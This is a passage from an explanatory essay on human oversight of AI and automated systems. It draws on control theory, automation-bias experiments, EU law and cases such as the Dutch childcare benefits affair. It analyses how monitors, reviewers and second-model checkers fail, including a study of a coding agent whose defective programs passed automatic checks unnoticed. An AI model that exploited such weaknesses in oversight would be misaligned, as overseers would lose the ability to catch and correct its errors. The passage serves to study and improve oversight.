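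It also follows that people can lose control without a machine gaining it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices suddenly collapsed. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, attribute the crash partly to large numbers of trading bots, which acted faster than people could manage. As far as anyone knows, neither the bots nor their owners were aiming for a crash.

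### The law of requisite variety

Ashby worked out a limit on what any controller can do. A controller tries to keep outcomes close to a goal despite disturbances, which are events that would otherwise push them away from it. Write D for the disturbance, R for the controller's response and E for the outcome. H measures how much each of them varies, in bits, so n equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ n bits. Ashby's law of requisite variety is

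H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

With 64 equally likely disturbances, H(D) is 6 bits. A controller with 8 responses has an H(R) of at most 3 bits, so at least 3 bits of variation remain in the outcome, as much as if eight outcomes were equally likely. We can check this by counting. If different disturbances always have different results under the same response, each response can produce the target outcome for at most one disturbance. Eight responses can therefore produce it for at most eight disturbances, and at least 56 lead to other outcomes.

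That "if" is the law's main assumption, and it often fails. Ashby set an exercise about a butler who expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only gin and sherry to satisfy whichever guest arrives, because sherry suits both men.

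More exactly, the assumption is that when we know the response, we are at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance. Write H(D|R) for the uncertainty that remains about D when we know R. The assumption is then H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), and the proof takes three steps:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides measure the uncertainty about D and R together

H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R), by the assumption

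H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E), because knowing R can't make E more uncertain on average

Together, these give H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D). The last term is zero if the controller always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. If its response is partly random, that randomness adds to the variation the controller is supposed to remove.

The surroundings can also absorb some disturbances without any response from the controller. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, calls this buffering and subtracts a further amount, K, from the minimum. For example, thick walls protect a room from a cold night before the thermostat responds. The law also doesn't distinguish between harmless and harmful variation. If all eight remaining outcomes are acceptable, the controller doesn't need more responses.

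### Overseeing a faster model

Suppose the email agent handles 1,000 messages a day, and each calls for one of 16 equally likely kinds of reply. Choosing all the replies takes 4,000 bits. If the head of the group has time to read 50 messages and choose replies to them, she supplies at most 200 bits, or a twentieth of the total.

She needs far fewer bits if the agent is usually right. Suppose it chooses the wrong kind of reply to exactly 20 of the 1,000 messages. Identifying those 20 takes about 138 bits, and choosing the right replies from the 15 alternatives for each takes about 78 more, so most of the information she needs is about where the mistakes are. If she reads 50 messages at random, she will find one of the 20 mistakes on average. Even if she has full authority to change any reply and knows exactly what it should be, she can't correct a mistake she hasn't seen. *The Agent Use of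 Agent Beings* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in general, arguing that an overseer who can't receive and send corrective information fast enough will fail, even with a good method and enough power to intervene.

Rules can help the head of the group control more because many disturbances repeat. Ashby gave the example of a heated water bath that might cool in a draught, warm up in sunshine or receive a cold object. A series of 400 such events has 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many to plan for one by one, but a machine with three rules, one for each kind of event, can deal with them all. Similarly, she could write one rule about unpublished results and have the agent apply it to thousands of messages.

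Baum and colleagues recommend that people who use AI agents set out in advance the rules, constraints and values the agent should follow, and when it must ask for help. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning a task, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring gets harder as a machine becomes faster and more independent, so the supervisor has to rely more on planning, teaching and learning. But a rule works only if its author anticipated the right kind of case, and the agent may misapply it. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether they see why a rule matters, but Baum and colleagues doubt that such a conversation will reliably change an AI agent's underlying dispositions.

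Sampling helps with this. If the head of the group reads 400 replies chosen at random and finds 8 mistakes, she can estimate the error rate at 2%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. She won't have found most of the mistakes, but she will know whether to rewrite the rules. She also has to keep sampling. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues from Ashby's law that a single audit is the wrong kind of oversight for AI agents, because they keep producing new behaviour afterwards. The paper calls this an application of the law, not a proof, which seems right because nobody has counted the disturbances.

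She can also use other machines. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes a division of labour in which machines deal with the variety while people set the boundaries and answer for the consequences. Ashby had described such an arrangement, in which one party sets the target and a separate regulator handles disturbances. If the regulator is perfect and obeys, the person who sets the target has complete control without handling any disturbance. Ashby also claimed that Hitler's supposedly total control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power". The two claims are compatible, because Hitler could personally handle only as much as one person can and depended on officials to act on his goals for the rest. Someone who uses a second model to check the first depends on the second model as Hitler depended on his officials, and needs a way to find out if it stops applying her goals.

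None of these methods helps much if the person finds a mistake afterwards and can't undo it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the examples of an agent emailing outsiders, making payments or changing a live database. It recommends software that holds a risky step until a person approves it, while continuing with steps that don't depend on the one being held. The person can then use a limited number of responses on the actions that nobody can undo.

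### Does a controller need a model of what it controls?

People often say that nobody can control a system they don't understand. Conant and Ashby (1970) seem to prove something like this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They use "model" in its older sense of a representation, such as a map of a country.

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system has a set of possible states, S, and a regulator has a set of possible responses, R. A state and a response together determine an outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), so that outcomes vary as little as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h: S → R, which means it always gives the same response to the same state.

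The proof starts with an optimal regulator that sometimes gives different responses to the same state, with different outcomes. If it used the response with the more common outcome a little more often, the outcomes would vary less, so it wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may therefore use several responses to the same state only if they all have the same outcome. It can then drop all but one response for each state and do just as well.

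The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby admit that some equally good regulators aren't models in their sense, though they call these regulators unnecessarily complex. Their definition of a model is also very loose. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives it counts as a "model" of the system, even though its responses carry no information about the system's state. And the regulator only has to keep outcomes constant, whether or not they are desirable, so a heating system that held a bedroom at exactly 3 degrees all winter would count as perfect.

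John Wentworth, in a comment quoted by *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, objects that the claim is "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* judges the theorem correct but trivial.

Two attempts to repair the good regulator theorem reach different conclusions. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, 2023) assumes that the regulator's memory is limited. If a regulator has to compress what it observes before it learns which of many tasks it will face, it has to keep everything that might matter about the system's state, and the most compact way to do that is an internal model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves instead that an observer can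 always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from what it senses. This theorem covers far more cases, but the beliefs belong partly to the observer's description and may be trivial. Neither result shows that a manager has to understand a neural network to control it. A manager who switches the network off whenever complaints exceed a limit may control the number of complaints quite well.

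Conant and Ashby also distinguish error-controlled from cause-controlled regulators, and this distinction is more useful for people who oversee machines. An error-controlled regulator responds to errors that have already happened, so it can never remove them all. A cause-controlled regulator responds to whatever is about to cause an error. For example, when ice-cold air hits a cow, sensors in its skin set off a response before its blood has cooled, and its blood temperature rises at first. Reviewers who wait for complaints about a new insult are using error control. If they learn of the insult from another website and add it to the rules before it reaches their own site, they are using cause control. To do this, they need to know something about what spreads insults, but not how the filter's model works.

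### Levels of automation and nested loops

Engineers have tried to grade how a decision is divided between the person and the machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its best-known later form is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
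| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale mainly describes who chooses the action and who can stop it. At level 3 the person makes every choice, but the computer may already have removed the best option. The computer does all the work at level 8, though it may be pursuing exactly the goal a person gave it. A single system can also operate at several levels. The content filter deletes some posts at level 7 or 8 but only gives reviewers a score for others. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI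 Interaction*, note that a version from 2000 applies the ten levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They object that even this version defines the person's role as whatever part of the job the designers haven't automated.

Schrills and Franke describe the person and the machine in the same terms, as parts of a shared control loop. Like a thermostat, the loop has an input, a reference to compare it with, and an output meant to reduce the difference between them. The person and the machine each contribute to all three.

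Schrills and Franke's model has three criteria for a shared loop. Input adequacy means that the person and the machine together have enough correct information. In an emergency department, software may use health records to predict how much care a patient needs, while a nurse knows that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more time. Reference consonance means that their aims and methods don't contradict each other, though they may differ. A moderation program that rewards curt, punitive replies, for example, will work against a manager who wants to help newcomers. Output operativity means that each enables the other to act usefully. When electricity is expensive, a thermostat that offers to lower the living room to 20 degrees for two hours does this better than one that only reports the price.

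Smaller loops operate inside the shared one. If a person notices that the software lacks a document, they can supply it and check whether the result improves. The software can also ask the person for something it lacks. So either side can correct the other, which a scale from human to machine control doesn't show. Schrills and Franke present their model as a way to organise research and design, and say that nobody has yet established whether its three qualities predict what people do. The model is more useful for finding where control fails than for measuring how much control each side has.

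### Meaningful human control

A person can take part in every decision without having any real control. Diplomats and campaigners discussing autonomous weapons in the 2010s worried about this and began to ask for "meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), they adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for actions that come from a decision-making process responsive to reasons.

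Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour. They distinguish reasons close to an action from more distant ones. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every reason to brake or change lanes, yet fail to follow its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) separates tracking people's reasons from tracking the world. A filter that faithfully applied the policy on satire but couldn't recognise satire would fail to track the world.

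Tracing requires at least one person in the design or use of the system who understands what it can do, both technically and morally, and who can properly answer for it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that not everyone involved has to meet the conditions, as long as some people do. So meaningful human control doesn't require a human in the loop. A well-designed filter could be under such control on a day when no reviewer was at work. A reviewer who approves posts without understanding the scores doesn't provide that control just by being there.

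The two conditions don't specify whose reasons count. A filter could track its managers' wish for more advertising and ignore its users' wish to be heard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes tracking in terms of the people the system affects, so such a filter would fail, but a company might count only its own reasons. The conditions also mix control with responsibility. An engineer may understand the filter and be the person who should answer for it, yet have no power to change it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends giving people responsibility only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the outcome. Otherwise the overseer may become what the legal scholar Fink, cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, calls a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented.

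### A test by intervention

Tracking is about what would happen if someone's reasons changed, so one way to test for it is to change them. Managers could switch the policy on satire from "delete" to "keep" for a random share of posts, without changing the model, and see whether deletions fall. They could then restore the old policy, have engineers replace the model with another of similar quality, and see whether deletions change. Here are invented results for 1,000 satirical posts on each of two websites.

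| | Deleted on site A | Deleted on site B |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, old model | 800 | 800 |
| New policy, old model | 60 | 760 |
| Old policy, new model | 780 | 300 |

The first row is not enough to tell the sites apart. But the results follow the managers' goal on site A and the model on site B, even if both companies have the same written rules and number of reviewers.

The second half of the test needs care, because breaking any essential part of a system changes the results. If someone swaps a boiler for a weaker one, the room gets colder, but that doesn't mean the boiler was in control. It helps to wait and see whether the results recover. If the thermostat keeps the weaker boiler on for longer and the room returns to 20 degrees, the setting is in control. The psychologist William Powers used a similar idea to find out what a person or animal is trying to control, by disturbing something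 and seeing whether they bring it back. On a website, recovery may take weeks, because reviewers first have to notice the change and engineers then have to retrain the model.

The test can't show where the managers' goal came from. If they decided to keep satire because the filter's monthly report left out the most offensive examples, whoever designed the report had some control over the policy. To detect this, someone would have to vary the report as well and see whether the managers chose differently.

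### Why a low override rate proves little

Companies sometimes report how often people overrule a machine, but a low rate could mean either that the machine is reliable or that the people have given up challenging it. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 of a model's recommendations and overrule 10, a rate of 1%. The model made 10 mistakes in the first reviewer's batch, and she caught them all. It made 200 in the second reviewer's batch, and he caught 10. If a manager secretly added 100 wrong recommendations to each reviewer's queue, the first would probably reject nearly all of them and the second about five.

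A low rate of intervention can also result from good control earlier on. Flemisch and colleagues compare people and intelligent machines to riders and horses, which negotiate speed and direction through the reins. A skilled rider on a well-trained horse seldom has to pull hard, but a sleeping rider doesn't pull hard either, so counting hard pulls alone wouldn't distinguish the two. We would need experiments to find out how often real reviewers resemble the sleeping rider.

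### Control in both directions

People and machines can take turns controlling something or control it at the same time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies partly automated cars, including an arrangement in which the driver gains full authority by applying force to the steering wheel. In that arrangement, it is always clear whether the driver or the car is steering. A rider and a horse share control more continuously, since each adjusts to the other.

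Reviewers and a content filter can adjust to each other too. Imagine that reviewers would at first delete 20% of borderline posts, while the model recommends deleting 40%. In each round, the reviewers become a little more used to the model's recommendations and move a tenth of the way towards its rate. Engineers then retrain the model on verdicts collected at the start of the round, which moves it three-tenths of the way towards the reviewers' rate. After one round the reviewers are at 22% and the model is at 34%. Eventually they meet at

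(0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 25%

Both the reviewers and the model influence the final deletion rate. If the reviewers had started 4 percentage points higher, the final rate would have been 3 points higher, while the same change in the model would have added only 1 point. The reviewers would therefore have three-quarters of the influence under the intervention test, and the model one quarter. By the end, the reviewers and the model delete posts at the same rate, so the reviewers may have almost nothing to overrule, even though their own rate has moved a quarter of the way towards the model's original rate.

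The managers' policy doesn't appear in the formula. If they wanted 20% and never checked, the rate would settle at 25% without anyone having chosen it. They could prevent this by regularly testing the reviewers on old cases with agreed answers. If that stopped the reviewers from drifting, the model's rate would gradually fall to 20%.

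## When a person supervises a model, who decides in practice?

A reviewer with full authority to overrule a model may still rarely change the outcome. Engineers met this problem long before language models, in chemical plants and aircraft where computers did the routine work and people monitored them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest harder.

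### What automation leaves to people

Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but the operators have had little practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while one who has only been watching for months may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

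Watching is also hard, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies often install a computer because it decides better than a person, and then ask a person to judge whether its decisions are correct, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

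Some recent evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skills in this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths called adenomas in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, they found adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI, compared with 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only an early sign that the endoscopists had come to rely on the software.

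### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten all correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Part of that gap may exist because right suggestions helped. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals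 in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what they managed without AI.

In a smaller experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly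 lower. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Mechanical Turk. These workers had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and they had good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias had tested experts on tasks that resembled their work.

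But an AI's advice can hurt even experts' judgments as often as it helps them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38.

Researchers have also looked for automation bias in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a program could hardly distinguish physicians' notes on consultations that the chatbot had assisted from notes on unassisted ones. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, so the result is little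 evidence of what they would do with a bad suggestion.

### Rejecting right answers

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The participants tended to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the model's.

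Something similar may explain a result with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complicated cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they may also have asked the wrong questions, and the trial didn't measure which.

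A supervisor who rejects more of a model's outputs isn't necessarily a better supervisor. In a study that Bainbridge cites, operators who had a computer to help them still made every decision themselves. Checking the computer only added to their work, and the system performed worse than it did without the computer.

### Supervising an agent

An AI agent acts as well as advises, so its supervisor has to decide whether to allow an action or whether finished work is good enough.

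Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of the required ones. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

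Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yet people in every group reported a high degree of control. The study was a simulation with no real money at risk, and some participants may have thought the lounge pass was a good idea. Still, it shows how users can adopt an agent's proposals as their own decisions after a few seconds' thought.

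Finished work can be even harder to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's program contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but still passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, even though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

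Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects participants fixed, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed about 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they didn't, and they spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Since a pause in typing can mean either careful thought or inattention, it is difficult for an employer to tell from activity logs who is supervising carefully.

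### When does a second check help?

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 40% of the errors, and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 start out wrong, and the reviewer corrects 20 of them. The reviewer also reverses an average of 9.5 of the 950 correct outputs, so 39.5 are wrong after review, or 3.95%.

In general, if the model's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly reverses a share r of the correct outputs, the final error rate is

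e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

and review reduces the number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)r. Small changes can reverse the result.

| Model wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 5.45% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 6.75% |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 1.59% |

In the second row, the reviewer has become inattentive. In the third, a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but does more harm overall, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. In the last row, the reviewer is the original one, but the model has improved. Review now makes results worse, as it does for this reviewer whenever the model's error rate is below about 2.4%. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the same review process may therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one without noticing.

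Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much damage the errors do, as well as how many there are. With the better model, the reviewer corrects 4 errors in 1,000 outputs and introduces 9.9. The review is still worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about two and a half times as much damage as each new one. Missing a cancer, for example, is usually worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test.

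In the original case, the reviewer leaves about 970 of the 1,000 outputs unchanged. The model therefore determines nearly all the outcomes, even though the reviewer could have changed any of them.

### When the law treats a human decision as real

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If this wording covered only processes with no person in them, a company could avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities therefore say, in guidelines adopted in 2018, that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

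The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU, went further in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her, it disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated such scores. It refused to reveal how it weighted the factors, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

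The judges held that the score could itself be a decision, because they interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with an insufficient score. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score falls under Article 22, even if an employee formally refuses the loan. Producing the score is then forbidden unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the person has safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

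The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the lender would have to explain the logic behind it but usually wouldn't know how the score worked, while SCHUFA would know but wouldn't have to explain it.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only evidence at another. This approach is sensible because it depends on what happens rather than on job titles. But banks might refuse most people with low scores because their own staff, looking at the same debts, reach the same conclusion. An intervention test that changed only the scores could rule that out.

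Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers should catch, so a provider could build a system that is easy to override but whose overseers fail to step in when they should.

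This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it that summer. The Council of the EU's statement on the change, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems already on the market before their date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

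### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair, which Kudina and van de Poel used to show why testing a model alone isn't enough, also shows how little a human check may achieve. Parents could claim a benefit that covered much of the cost of childcare. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had scored high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

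An official in that position could check a family's paperwork but not the model's reasoning. The official could examine a suspicious invoice if that had produced the score, but if the applicant's nationality had produced it, the file contained nothing to find and the official couldn't know that. The official might then treat an ordinary missing signature as the problem the model had detected. This may be why requiring a person to look at every case protected families so little.

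The authority often demanded the full amount back when parents could not account for a small part of it, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The affair affected tens of thousands of families. A parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

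The model influenced which families came under suspicion, but the rules largely determined what happened to them next. People chose the harsh approach to repayment, which the courts upheld for years. Officials had also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a particular childcare agency. Article 22 might not have helped much, because a person did examine the flagged applications. After SCHUFA, a family could argue that the score was itself a decision, but they would have to show that officials relied on it heavily, not just that it had put the family in the queue for review.

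### Who takes the blame?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks laws requiring human oversight often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. He also argued that assuming they can makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and harder to hold anyone responsible for the results. Bainbridge had noticed that the public won't accept high-risk systems without people involved, which is a reason to keep them there regardless of their skill.

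Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. Some failures seem impossible to catch any other way. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily discover these error rates.

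After an accident, the person overseeing an automated system can take the blame despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the overseer similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and could have braked, but the investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' tendency to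 relax when automation seems to work, the problem Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier.

Doctors may face a similar risk. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one. If a hospital expects its doctors to check an AI's advice without giving them the time or information to do so, the doctors could carry most of the legal risk for a system they barely control.

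### Designs that help

Simple changes can improve oversight. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. That is a far higher error rate than a doctor would expect from a good model. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how likely the recommendation was to be right. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. The traffic light was based on ratings from three other language models, so the physicians supervised ChatGPT better partly because those ratings directed their attention. Presumably they would do worse if the other models rated a mistaken recommendation as likely to be right.

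Some designers ask people to reach their own conclusion before seeing the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but people who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept a better one. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their own assessment first did no better than those who saw the model's first. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made an initial estimate every time but still abandoned 38 correct answers.

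It also helps if errors are easy to see. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, and Bainbridge had advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". But one visible failure may not keep a supervisor alert for long, though the numbers here are small. Participants fixed 12 out of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 out of 11 when one correct program came in between.

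Supervision can work well when the AI's output is easy to check, as in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of over 105,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests that this kind of AI helps because it points to a specific place on an image that a radiologist can quickly inspect. A doctor checking a fluent diagnosis from a language model may have to repeat most of the reasoning.

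Better displays don't always solve that problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's outputs can't reliably catch its errors, and that people should supervise it while it works. That would give them more chances to step in, but it would also require more sustained attention, which people find difficult.

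Secretly planting errors can help distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, but planting too many could do harm. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In the reviewer calculation, that distrust could raise the share of correct outputs that people reverse. Occasional tests, with the planted errors removed before they affect anyone, would probably do less damage than frequent ones.

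Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or training them on simulators if that was impractical. Endoscopists could similarly do some examinations without AI. But in one trial of 685 patients, AI support raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors who work without AI to stay in practice might therefore miss some growths that the software would have found.

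## How do models direct the people who use them or work under them?

A person who supervises a model may gradually change in response to it, as the content filter's reviewers did when they moved towards the model's deletion rate. Chatbot users can change in the same way. Suppose we can place a person's and a model's views on some question on a scale, with the person at 0 and the model at 100. At each step, the person moves 10% of the way towards the model's position, and the model, through retraining, moves 1% of the way towards the person's. After ten steps, the person is at about 63 and the model at about 94. They eventually meet at

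(0.01 × 0 + 0.1 × 100) / (0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 91

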